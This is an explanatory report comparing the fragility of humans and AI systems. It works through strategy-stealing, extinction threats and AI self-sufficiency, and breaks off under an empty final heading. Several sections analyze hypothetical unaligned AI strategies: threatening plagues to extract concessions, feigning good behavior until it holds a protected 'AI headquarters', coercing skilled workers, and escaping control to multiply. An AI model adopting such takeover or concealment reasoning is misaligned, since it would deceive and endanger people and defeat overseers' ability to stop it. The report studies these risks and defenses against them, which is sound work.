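# Are Humans Easier to Harm Than AI Systems? How the Vulnerabilities of People and Digital Agents Compare

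## What is being compared, and why the question arose

Whether biological humans are easier to injure, kill or wipe out than software running on computers is a question in AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could cause grave harm and how people might prevent it. The answer matters particularly if an AI with goals of its own comes into conflict with people and other AI systems take the people's side. If a plague or a long power failure would hurt one side far more than the other, the more fragile side could lose even if it had more money, land and computers.

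In this report, a digital agent is an AI system that exists as software and pursues tasks by itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent slightly more narrowly, as a system that makes plans, works through tasks with many steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves, called its principals, want. An unaligned AI pursues goals that people did not intend and would not endorse.

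### What a digital agent physically is

A digital agent is built around a model, a program that turns inputs such as text into outputs. Models differ mostly in their weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes as the numerical parameters that capture what a model has learned. During training, computers adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. The resulting weights are stored in one or more files. The model card (a technical summary) for *Kimi K3*, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing power, lists 96 files for it totaling about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive.

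To run an AI agent, someone has to load the model's weights from a drive into the memory of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks require, and supply electricity and cooling for as long as the agent runs. The model card for Kimi K3 lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 accelerators, which is data-center equipment. Other software passes instructions to the model, carries out the actions it selects, such as editing a file, and keeps notes on the work so far. Operators can run many copies from the same weights, in one building or on several continents, and these copies differ only in their tasks and notes. When a copy stops, the weights are unchanged, but any unsaved notes are lost.

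Storing a model costs far less than running it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and described this as a small, low-cost step. But the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number offered, so the company retires old ones. Claude Opus 3 was retired on January 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but paying subscribers can still use it.

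Human biology has no equivalent of this division between a file and the machine that runs it. A person's memories and skills are stored in the same body that has to eat and breathe, and they are lost when it dies, except for what the person has taught or written down. Children inherit genes, which are a kind of stored file, but genes don't contain what the parents learned.

### Four kinds of loss

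"Easier to harm" can refer to at least four different losses, and arguments about humans and AI often slide from one to another.

| Loss | For people | For digital agents |
|---|---|---|
| One individual | A person dies | A copy stops, and its unsaved notes disappear |
| Most of a population | Most living people die | Most running copies stop |
| The whole species or lineage | Too few people remain to carry on the species | No usable weights survive anywhere, and nobody can train a replacement |
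| The supporting industry | Farms, water systems, hospitals and power plants stop working | Power plants, data centers and chip factories stop working |

If electric grids failed everywhere for a year, with no other damage, backup generators would keep data centers running for some days. When the fuel ran out, every AI copy in them would stop. Almost everyone would still be alive at that point. Over the following months, hunger, cold and dirty water would kill a great many people, perhaps most of those in large cities. But some would survive, and hundreds of millions of people already live without a grid connection. Whether counted by individuals or by population, humans would fare better than digital agents over the year, since some people would still be alive and hardly any copies would be running.

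Counting only permanent losses changes the ranking. The weights would survive undamaged on their drives, and every model could return to service with all it had learned, but the people who died could not be brought back. Considering the supporting industry changes the ranking again, because someone has to repair the grid, and today the surviving people could start that work but the models could not. Since a single event produces all of these rankings, a claim that humans are more or less fragile than AI means little unless it specifies the kind of loss.

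Wiping out a lineage also differs from the other losses in that it requires reaching every member. This is very hard when a model's developer has published the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall weights after release, since anyone may have downloaded them to a private computer or a cloud account. A developer that guards its weights closely against theft probably keeps them in fewer places, which makes their total loss somewhat easier. Either way, if the weights survive but there are no machines to run them, the lineage persists roughly as a frozen embryo does.

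### The strategy-stealing assumption

The comparison would matter little if the side with more resources always won. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, examined a claim of that sort by imagining a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. One might hope that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving purposes that humans like. That hope depends on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence.

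Flexible influence means resources and power that their owner can decide how to use later, such as money, computers, energy and land. This flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants only to make paperclips already does. Comparing the two fairly requires a common measure. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, an earlier post by the researcher Jessica Taylor, quotes Christiano's argument that many different values share nearly the same intermediate goals, so an observer can compare how well different agents pursue those. If the paperclip AI earns money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and pay the proceeds into its principals' account. Some strategies are harder to copy. Christiano's example is a parliament with obscure rules, in which a clever maneuver favors one set of values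 and is of no use to anyone with different ones.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of games such as tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts. In such a game the second player cannot have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, and both players cannot win. Christiano meant that an aligned AI as capable as the unaligned one could find equally good plans by the same kind of search. It would not need to spy on its rival, just as the first player in the proof does not need to watch the second player and copy the moves.

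### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano's figure of 99% relies on a proof by Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. They may depend on an unknown fact about the world, *X*, such as the color of the sun in Taylor's earlier posts. The game is symmetric if players who trade actions also trade shares, so who a player is doesn't affect their share.

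Taylor's theorem says that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected prize if it knows how the other side chooses its actions. This holds whatever *X* is. In Christiano's case *k* is 100, and the proof is as follows.

1. The minority holds 1% of the players and picks its actions by some method, possibly a random one.
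2. The majority splits into 99 groups, each the size of the minority.
3. Each group, independently of the rest, picks its actions by the minority's method.
4. All 100 groups are now doing the same thing, so by symmetry they all expect the same share.
5. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects 1/100 and the majority as a whole expects 99/100.

The majority never has to find out the truth about *X*. If the minority's method happens to rest on a correct guess about the sun, the 99 groups benefit from that guess too.

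The result guarantees a majority only a share in proportion to its size, and only when the majority divides evenly into groups the size of the minority. Consider five players who each pick red or blue, after which everyone on the more popular color pays a dollar into a pot that the others split. (If all five pick the same color, nobody pays.) Two allies pick one color each. Their three opponents lose three dollars between them if they all pick the same color, and fifty cents if they divide two and one. Rescaled so that the shares add up to 1, the three can get at most half of the prize, though they make up 60% of the players. Two of them can match the allied pair by picking one color each, but the third then ends up on the more popular color and loses a dollar. The problem does not arise in Christiano's example, because a split of 99 to 1 leaves nobody over.

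Taylor herself raised a harder problem, which is that it is unclear what copying a strategy would mean outside a game. The best way to gather resources depends on one's position and existing resources, so a majority would have to copy the other side's way of turning circumstances into a plan, and she did not think it obvious how to do that. She also considered whether a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. This is a less serious problem, because each of the 99 groups has to coordinate only within itself and so needs no more secrecy than the minority does. The majority must still learn the minority's method, however.

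Christiano admitted that he had no clean argument for the assumption outside such games, but he thought it plausible enough to serve as a default. He listed eleven ways it could fail, including the fragility of the human body. The most important, in his view, was that people might learn to build capable AI without learning to align it, which would leave humans with no comparable AI to use. Some readers concluded from the list that the assumption is mostly false.

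### How fragility breaks the symmetry

Taylor's proof works only if a player's payoff does not depend on who the player is, and a difference in fragility can break that condition. Suppose the game contains a move that kills any player who needs food and air and leaves other players unharmed. An unaligned AI could make that move and survive, but a group of humans that made it would die. Step 4 of the proof then fails, and the theorem no longer guarantees the majority anything. The AI might not have to make the move, since a credible threat could win concessions, and the humans would have no equivalent threat to win them back.

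Players in Taylor's game also cannot die, so a majority always has time to use a good method once it knows of one. In a real conflict, a side that eliminated the other first would leave nobody to copy its strategy. Christiano wrote that present decisions affect the long-run future mainly by changing how much weight different preferences carry or by causing extinction, and the theorem covers only the first of these.

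Fragile AI systems would also break the symmetry, though less simply. Aligned and unaligned AI run on the same kinds of chips and draw on the same kinds of power plants, so a weakness common to all digital agents would hurt both sides. Only one side has the liability of human bodies to keep alive, but its humans can go on living when the computers are off. The main views differ on which of these differences matters more.

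One view is that humans are easier to harm, because an unaligned AI could use or threaten plagues and damage to the living environment that would not harm the AI itself. Another is that AI systems are easier to harm, because they cannot run for long without a large and delicate industry that people still operate. A third is that humans are fragile, but aligned AI could protect them using few enough resources that the difference would not decide the outcome.

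## The case that humans are easier to harm

The argument that humans are easier to harm than AI systems depends on both a few facts about bodies and software, which hardly anyone disputes, and several forecasts about what an unaligned AI could do. The table lists these premises in order and shows what would change if each one were false.

| Premise | Kind of claim | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
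| Human bodies work only within a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food | Physical fact | People could sit out damage to their surroundings |
| Nearly all people share one planet's air, food and climate | Physical fact, though settlements elsewhere could change it | Some people would be out of reach |
| Some agents spread from body to body and leave chips untouched | Physical fact | Every weapon would endanger the attacker's own hardware |
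| Anyone can copy software exactly, so destroying one copy loses little | Physical fact, provided that the weights survive somewhere | Losing a copy would be like losing a person |
| Someone will build an unaligned AI able to plan and fight against people | Forecast | Nobody would exploit the weakness in this way |
| That AI could kill everyone, or make a believable threat to | Forecast | The survivors could fight on |
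| It could keep running afterwards without human workers | Forecast | The attack would be suicidal |
| Aligned AI could not protect people cheaply enough | Forecast | The weakness would be real but would cost little |

The four physical facts show that at least one kind of harm affects people but not computers. Infectious disease is the clearest example. Human bodies are so alike that a germ able to kill one person can usually kill many others. A plague is therefore a correlated failure, in which many units fail together because they share a weakness. Copies of an AI model also share weaknesses, since they run from the same weights, but they are not vulnerable to disease.

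The forecasts are harder to weigh, partly because they depend on one another. An AI that could run mines and factories without people would probably also be good at designing weapons and at hiding from anyone who wanted to switch it off. Suppose each of the first three forecasts had an even chance of being true. If they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight, but if they were always true or false together, it would be one in two. The forecast about the cost of protection may be less likely to hold if the others do, because progress that helps an attacker design weapons also helps aligned AI design defenses.

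### What a threat could win

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) lists "human fragility" as the fourth of eleven ways the assumption could fail. People need the biosphere for food, breathable air and a tolerable climate, but paperclips don't. An AI that cares only about paperclips could therefore gain by threatening to release a plague or wreck ecosystems, since carrying out the threat would destroy little that it values.

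In Christiano's split, humans hold 99% and the AI holds 1%. If the humans believe that refusing a demand brings a 10% chance of extinction, and they value the future in proportion to their share of it, refusing leaves them with an expected share of about 89%. They would do better to give up any amount less than about 10 percentage points, so the AI could use such a threat to end with almost 11% without using any of its resources. Taylor's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it assumes that the prize always has the same size, and here one player is threatening to destroy it.

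The calculation is crude. People who paid once would expect another demand, and a government might do better to commit in advance never to pay. Christiano also lists threats to destroy value separately, and it is hard to predict how such bargaining would end.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar argument in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said that an AI with a weapon that could kill most people would have a deterrent like a nuclear superpower's. People who discovered that their AI systems were misbehaving could normally destroy the server farms, but Shulman doubted that they would do so once an AI had shown that it could kill the great majority of people in every country.

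Patel objected that governments should prefer losing most of their population to losing all power to an AI. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and promises of good treatment that might be kept. He did not think such a threat would be enough to take over the world, but it could hold off countermeasures while the AI built machines that could last without people.

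Nuclear deterrence between states works because each has a population to lose. Shulman suspected that deterrence would restrain an unaligned AI much less. Developers constantly create and discard running copies during training, so the resulting goals probably include little concern for any single copy. Such an AI would instead aim to preserve some copies and the means to rebuild. Patel compared the copies to worker ants that die for their queen.

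How much easy copying protects AI systems depends on a forecast about future technology. Surviving copies would need equipment that could rebuild an industry from almost nothing. Shulman said that this equipment would have to be very large with current technology, and that a compact version would require technology the AI had yet to develop.

### When the principal dies

In his passage on fragility, Christiano also points out that an aligned AI's goal of doing what a particular person wants is simple only while that person is alive. Until the person dies, the AI can gather resources, keep them under that person's control, and ask how to use them. Afterward, it has nobody to ask and needs another way to decide what the resources are for.

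If the person an AI serves dies, the AI could follow a will, obey an heir or predict what the dead person would have wanted. But each of these is harder to specify than obeying a living person, and a mistake could misdirect everything the AI had gathered. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would not have this problem. So an attacker could defeat a side whose AIs serve people by killing those people, even if all of that side's data centers survived.

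People can also be a weak point while they are alive, because protecting their bodies does not protect their judgment. In the discussion under Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai argued that human users make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, so an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that simply pursues what is best for its users, particularly if unaligned AI can take advantage of them. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources are useful, and would gather them even if its user could not see why they mattered. But he shared the worry that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

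### Everyone dying at once

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI would be at least as deadly as a scenario in which everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

He offered this as a lower bound. The microscopic machines he described, which nobody has built, were only an example of what he thinks physics allows, and he expected a more capable mind to find something at least as good. He predicted that such an AI, given any reasonable channel to the outside world, would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming capabilities that did not depend on human infrastructure.

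A sudden catastrophe is more dangerous than a slow one. A disease that spreads over months gives people time to isolate themselves and gives aligned AI time to look for a treatment. If everyone died in the same second, there would be no time to respond and nobody left to rebuild.

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail, but Yudkowsky's larger argument is that the first serious failure with AI would kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from it. He also expected that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others could. People would then have to survive every attempt by an unaligned AI to wipe them out. If six such systems each had an independent one in ten chance of succeeding, people would have about a 53% chance of surviving all six.

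He has kept to this view. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares presented one possible extinction scenario. A largely approving review, *Book Review*, explained that "it" means superintelligence, or AI smarter and more capable than humans. The review said the title's claim applies if conditions and techniques are anything like today's, though the reviewer would still have added "probably".

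Another review, in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that the book had left open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" is short for transformative AI) argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably bring about its own end too.

### Winning by numbers

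Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, thinks AI systems could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog, Cold Takes, he used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He set aside whether AI systems would try to do this and assumed, for the sake of argument, that people for some strange reason kept building AI systems that had human-like abilities to plan and do research and that worked together to overthrow humanity.

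Karnofsky's figures build on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power it would take to train and run an AI that can do what people do. In his scenario, a developer trains the first such model around 2036, and it can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

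With as much computing as it took to train the system, the developer could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and search for ways to run more copies on the same machines, which might take their number into the billions. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization over the Internet.

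People could respond by unplugging the servers. Karnofsky accepted that an attack on the few places that hold most of the servers would drastically cut the number of AI systems. He therefore expected hostile AI systems to behave well until they had an "AI headquarters", a site where they could run servers and factories in safety. A human ally might own the site on paper, so the authorities would have trouble recognizing it. It could be small, underground or one of many. Once it held enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

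He did not think that dividing AI among rival companies and governments would help much if the AI systems on every side cooperated against people. Keeping the number of AI systems low would create a different danger, which he described using Shulman's image of dry tinder waiting for sparks. A single AI that escaped control could rent computers, earn money and multiply, with few other AI systems to compete with it.

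Most of Karnofsky's argument would still apply if human bodies were as sturdy as servers. He mentioned biological weapons, but also robots, conventional arms and control of other people's computers. His argument bears on fragility mainly as a reason to think that AI systems would be hard to harm. A population of AI copies could hide in places that soldiers can't reach and replace its losses as fast as it could find hardware, while people need about two decades to raise an adult.

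### Doubts about the 2036 scenario

Karnofsky's scenario is deliberately simple, and parts of it look doubtful, including the cost. In 2021 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. If the price halved every two and a half to four years, they would still cost roughly $150 billion to $750 billion in 2036. Karnofsky noted that 10³⁰ operations was about ten times what Cotra's central estimate implied would be available that year.

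A project of that size would probably involve a government. With rivals close behind, that government might put the copies to work on weapons, mining and surveillance before letting them do profitable research.

It is also unclear what hundreds of millions of new workers would do. They could design drugs and machines, but clinical trials, factory construction and regulatory approval take time that extra copies can't shorten much. If other developers caught up within six months to two years, the first developer might never turn most of its ideas into wealth. Human managers also could not divide the work among that many workers and direct them, though AI supervisors perhaps could.

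The copies might not cooperate, either. Copies of one model might predict each other well, but two nearly identical agents can still compete for the same thing. Developers might adjust copies for different jobs, and copies that kept learning after release would gradually become less alike.

These doubts weaken the case for a vast AI population, but an unaligned AI might not need one. A much smaller number of capable copies in a protected place could be dangerous enough, and governments might build such places. A state that feared theft or attack by a rival would have good reason to put its best AI in a site with its own power supply and protection against missiles. If that AI turned out to be unaligned, it would already be in a protected site. It would still need fuel, spare parts and new chips, which today come from industries that people run.

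## The case that AI systems are easier to harm

Christiano qualified his point about human fragility by adding that values implemented in machines also rely on complex infrastructure, which may turn out to be the greater liability. People who think AI systems are easier to harm argue that if a plague wiped out humanity, it would leave chips untouched, but the chips would later fail because nobody would be left to maintain them. If they are right, an unaligned AI that threatened to wipe out humanity would also be threatening itself, and people would have less reason to give in.

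### Why killing everyone might be suicide

AI Impacts, a project that researches the future effects of AI, begins with Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody falls over dead in the same second. It notes that one side can make its opponent lose a conflict without winning it, because both sides can lose.

An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on human workers would also destroy itself. In a society like today's, the dead would include everyone who runs power plants and replaces their worn parts, and everyone who makes advanced chips. A few companies, scattered around the world, handle each step of chipmaking. Their engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organizations have struggled to copy it.

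According to this argument, an AI that understands its position and wants to survive has a motive to wait until it can replace everything people do for it. AI Impacts considers four objections.

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain alone, but argues that the AI couldn't be confident of this without trying, so killing everyone first would stake its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human hands wouldn't guarantee that it had those skills, since most people have such hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

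The journalist Timothy B. Lee offered a thought experiment that supports this answer in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with Cotra. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. An AI that had killed everyone would face the same task without any human help.

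Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This second reply depends on how long the existing equipment would last while the AI was learning. AI Impacts puts the life of an AI chip at five to seven years, much less than Lee's decades.

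AI Impacts also treats the gamble as unacceptable without considering the AI's chances of surviving if it waits. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of learning to sustain itself after killing everyone. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving by waiting, it should wait. But if people have begun to suspect it and it puts that chance at 20%, it would do better to attack. So an AI's need for people restrains it least when it expects them to shut it down soon.

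AI Impacts argues that people would probably notice if the AI practiced the necessary skills before attacking anyone. It is hard to tell whether a very intelligent AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to see that it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid.

That answer assumes that an AI's practice would look suspicious, but much of it could look like ordinary business. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to put companies under great pressure to build more factories and automate them. An AI could then learn the work with its employers' approval. Lee was less sure that automation would go that far. He suspected that chip companies had already automated most routine tasks, and he thought that in many industries it would be cheapest for machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest. In that case, the AI would never practice the part left to people.

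Companies also have little reason to test whether mines, power plants and chip factories can all run at once with nobody there. An AI trying to find out would have to arrange the test itself, which would be harder to disguise as ordinary business.

An AI could instead spare the experts and persuade or force them to work until it has learned what they know. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and that these people are more numerous and more widely scattered than a group it could choose for itself.

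The strength of this reply depends on how many people the AI needs. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She could imagine the number falling to thousands, with the AI giving unskilled workers instructions through earpieces. If the AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, she said, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would become a serious concern. Lee thought thousands would be far too few, because people all over the world do necessary jobs that machines can't. If a mine in Chile produces a necessary material, for example, somebody has to be there to do that work.

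But the AI would not need all these people to take its side. A miner usually doesn't know who will end up with the copper, and would go on working for wages whoever owned the company. It would be much harder to keep millions of workers fed, paid and ignorant while killing everyone else. The AI would therefore do better to rule people than to exterminate them.

One reply to the AI Impacts essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* predicted that a greedy AI would become self-sufficient most quickly and with the fewest resources by keeping some people around, perhaps for generations. The species would then survive, but people could still lose everything else. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, claimed that AI systems live in symbiosis with humans and would commit mass suicide by exterminating them. A critic answered that humans also depend on animals,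 and that this has led people to keep a great many of them as livestock.

None of this would restrain an AI that didn't care whether it survived. AI Impacts responds that the scenario it criticizes assumes an AI with long-term goals, which the AI has to survive to pursue. An AI without such goals would have less reason to gather power and resources, and so less reason to kill everyone. But some people kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts accepts that an AI might do something similar.

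The response covers an AI that plans well, but an AI can aim to survive and still misjudge what it needs to do so. Another reader of the essay compared this possibility to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. He imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent set up in 2023 with instructions to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI and seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power without thinking through the consequences. When it later needs a repair, it tries to call the people who would do it, but nobody answers. An AI like this would be very fragile, but people would still die.

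### Thinking from the AI's side

A commenter on the AI Impacts essay agreed that an AI seeking power would need people for at least some time, and was interested in how long. But he complained that the essay didn't try to answer that, because its author had never imagined being an AI trying to solve these problems. As a result, he said, the essay missed obvious partial solutions and overstated the difficulties.

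The complaint seems fair. AI Impacts writes as if an AI would have to keep the whole supply chain going, but an AI that had the world to itself would need much less. It could use electricity that homes and factories no longer needed, take parts from idle machines, and close most data centers to keep a few running. It wouldn't need a chip factory on the first day if it could build one before its last chips failed. These measures would give it more time, but none of them would replace the workers needed from the start to keep a power plant running.

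Another reader disputed the scenario itself, arguing that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have secured its independence, or would at least foresee the problem. Yudkowsky also predicts this independence, but AI Impacts is considering an AI that attacks a society like the current one.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. A disease might be enough to kill most people, but replacing their work would take mines, factories and power plants. So an AI could gain the ability to kill everyone some time before it could operate without them, and the murder-suicide argument applies to that period. The reader who disputed the scenario thought the period might last a year or two, not days, if the AI could improve itself without restriction and had help from people it had deceived.

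### A machine more delicate than an animal

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, extended the argument to conclude that an AI with its own goals might be extremely gentle. He was responding to a mathematical model in which an agent spends resources to change the regions of a universe into states it prefers. In that model, extra resources never leave the agent worse off, so it takes over the regions where humans live unless it values those regions as they are.

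Neyer objected that the model's agent knows everything, exists apart from its resources and owns things that never wear out. He thought these simplifications were harmless individually but misleading together. He argued that a real AI would be "a fragile machine, much more delicate than any animal", made of processors, cables, pumps and fans that could fail at any time and couldn't heal themselves as an animal's cells can. It would also have only a rough idea of which things in the world it depended on.

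Suppose such an AI has to decide whether a power plant and its workers are resources it can use up or things it needs to live. Protecting too much is the safer mistake, because the AI loses only a little by protecting something it doesn't need but may die if it destroys something it does. Neyer thought this would lead the AI to support the people around it.

He didn't think copying would remove the danger. Copies in two data centers might each conclude that the other was damaged and behaving incorrectly, with no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

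Donald Hobson, a commenter, accepted that the description might fit an AI when it first starts up. But he expected a mature AI to be "a very robust machine", built from the toughest components it could design and with spares for everything. He thought the AI would depend on human-made chips at first but would quickly fix that weakness. He also found Neyer's argument inconsistent, because the AI in it trusts humans with entirely different goals but fears an exact copy of itself. Richard Ngo, another commenter, said that in the AI's place he might not fully trust copies of himself but would trust them far more than anyone else.

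Hobson's answer assumes the AI already has the technology it would need to develop, and nobody has built components like the ones he described. Aaro Salosensaari, a third commenter, warned against reasoning from what is easy to imagine doing in an AI's place. To take over its own upkeep, an AI would have to understand all the economic activity that maintains even one data center. If it acted on a flawed understanding, it might fail and also wreck the economy, which would be a disaster for people.

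Neyer asked why an AI would bother to solve these problems, though he didn't deny that it could. He had worked on data center reliability at Google, where getting a robot to reconnect optical cables reliably proved very hard. A human body can do that job, runs on about 90 watts and repairs itself.

Hobson answered that people are expensive in other ways. They need years of training, shielding from radiation, and food from plants, which he said capture sunlight about a tenth as well as solar panels. They also make trouble when treated badly. An AI planning for millions of years would care more about safety than cost, so it might prefer robots that took ten times as long.

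Ngo thought Neyer had a good argument against killing humans suddenly, but not against gradually replacing them through automation. He argued that labor that is cheap now won't always be the cheapest, and that automation also takes decisions away from humans. He also said that rulers who needed cheap labor have often enslaved people instead of treating them gently. Neyer accepted the point about gradual replacement and suggested that people watch for signs of it, such as a sealed data center whose machines repair everything inside and need only discarded electronics from outside.

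### Whether the fragility would last

These exchanges mix two claims, that AI systems are more fragile than humanity today and that they will necessarily remain so.

The claim that AI systems are more fragile than people has strong support if fragility means dependence on industry. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith says an AI would have to control mining and refining, chip and data center construction, and robot manufacturing before it could safely do without people. Smith thinks robotics is still so rudimentary that AI will need humans to act for it in the physical world for years.

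The second claim, that AI systems must stay fragile, is much weaker. A reply to *The AI apocalypse myth* granted that exterminating humans would probably be suicidal for AI systems today, but pointed out that this would change once AI systems could maintain and extend the industries that support them. Proving the claim would require finding a task that machines can never take over.

Lee pointed out that engineers can build airplanes that outperform birds in some respects, but they don't know how to build something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He suggested that the human hand may have a similar advantage, because it is made of living cells that heal and no factory can make anything like that. Matching it might take a different kind of technology and decades of work, but he thought that smart enough AI would probably find a way. Cotra replied that AI systems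 might skip ordinary robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

Living things repair and reproduce themselves, so physics allows machines that do the same. But a population of tiny self-copying machines with the same design could be vulnerable to something like an infectious disease. Chips don't have this weakness, and an AI that relied on such machines would have to guard against it.

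## The case that people can be protected well enough

If AI systems learn to maintain themselves, their need for human workers will stop protecting people. A third view is that people don't need that protection if they control most of the world's resources and have capable AI on their side. Their bodies would still be fragile, but they could defend themselves well enough that this wouldn't determine the outcome of a conflict.

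### Stopping a minority without copying it

Christiano remarked in his essay that in practice a large coalition has a better option than strategy-stealing, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources starts work on a weapon that kills people and spares machines. The holders of the other 99% would gain nothing from building the same weapon, but they could seize the laboratory or cut off its power. The same reasoning applies to milder contests. Christiano suggested that if an AI gained ground by saving everything while people spent most of their income on living, the majority could tax savers.

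This requires the majority to stay united. One reader agreed that people would probably keep their 99% of resources if they had solved alignment and were not fighting among themselves, but was unsure how they would get into that position. That reader usually worried about scenarios in which people release unaligned AI and it ends up with most of the resources.

The majority must also be willing to take risks. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a game in which player A would rather lose than see both sides destroyed, while player B cares only about winning. A gets 3 points for winning, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 for winning and 0 otherwise. A goes first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that has a 60% chance of making A win and a 40% chance of making both lose. If A passes, B can press the button with the same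 odds in B's favor. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If A passed, B would press, because a 60% chance of winning beats 50%. Passing is therefore worth only 1.2 points to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering 2, so A surrenders immediately despite having the first chance at the button. If better protection raised A's chance of winning after pressing above two-thirds, A would do better to press.

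### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) makes one of the most detailed arguments that people could be protected. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was responding to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030 and comes to see people as an obstacle. It releases biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone and then kill most of them within hours. Drones hunt down the survivors.

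Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but he accepted its pace for the sake of argument and objected that only the attacker seems to benefit. The scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and Buterin argued that such a world should also have much cleaner indoor air, tests that detect an infection within hours, and quick ways to prepare people's immune systems for a new disease. He guessed that these measures together could cut the spread of airborne diseases 10 to 20 times. New manufacturing methods would let communities make the equipment without global supply chains. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

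Buterin thought a biological war would still be extremely dangerous, but that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI already in a powerful position from attacking. This also bears on Christiano's worry about threats, because if an AI can't be confident of killing nearly everyone, its threats are less believable and it has more to fear from the survivors.

His argument depends on three conditions. First, local authorities must run physical security, including defenses against disease and drones, and Consensus-1 must not control all of those authorities. Second, it must be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking. Third, it must be unable to persuade people that they don't need defenses.

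He thought the first could go either way, depending on whether governments chose locally developed systems or all relied on one supplier. He was more optimistic than most experts about hacking. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws, but developers with similar tools could find those flaws before release. Against persuasion, he wanted people to have AI on their own devices that was loyal to them and could analyze what they were being told. He conceded that getting this to everyone in time would be very difficult, and suggested that protecting politicians, civil servants and other direct decision-makers might be enough.

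He therefore favors spreading AI capabilities widely. He considers it risky to build one dominant AI, even if its makers believe it is aligned, because nobody else would be able to resist it if they were wrong. He still supports slowing the development of superintelligent AI, since that would give defenders more time.

### Who would build the defenses

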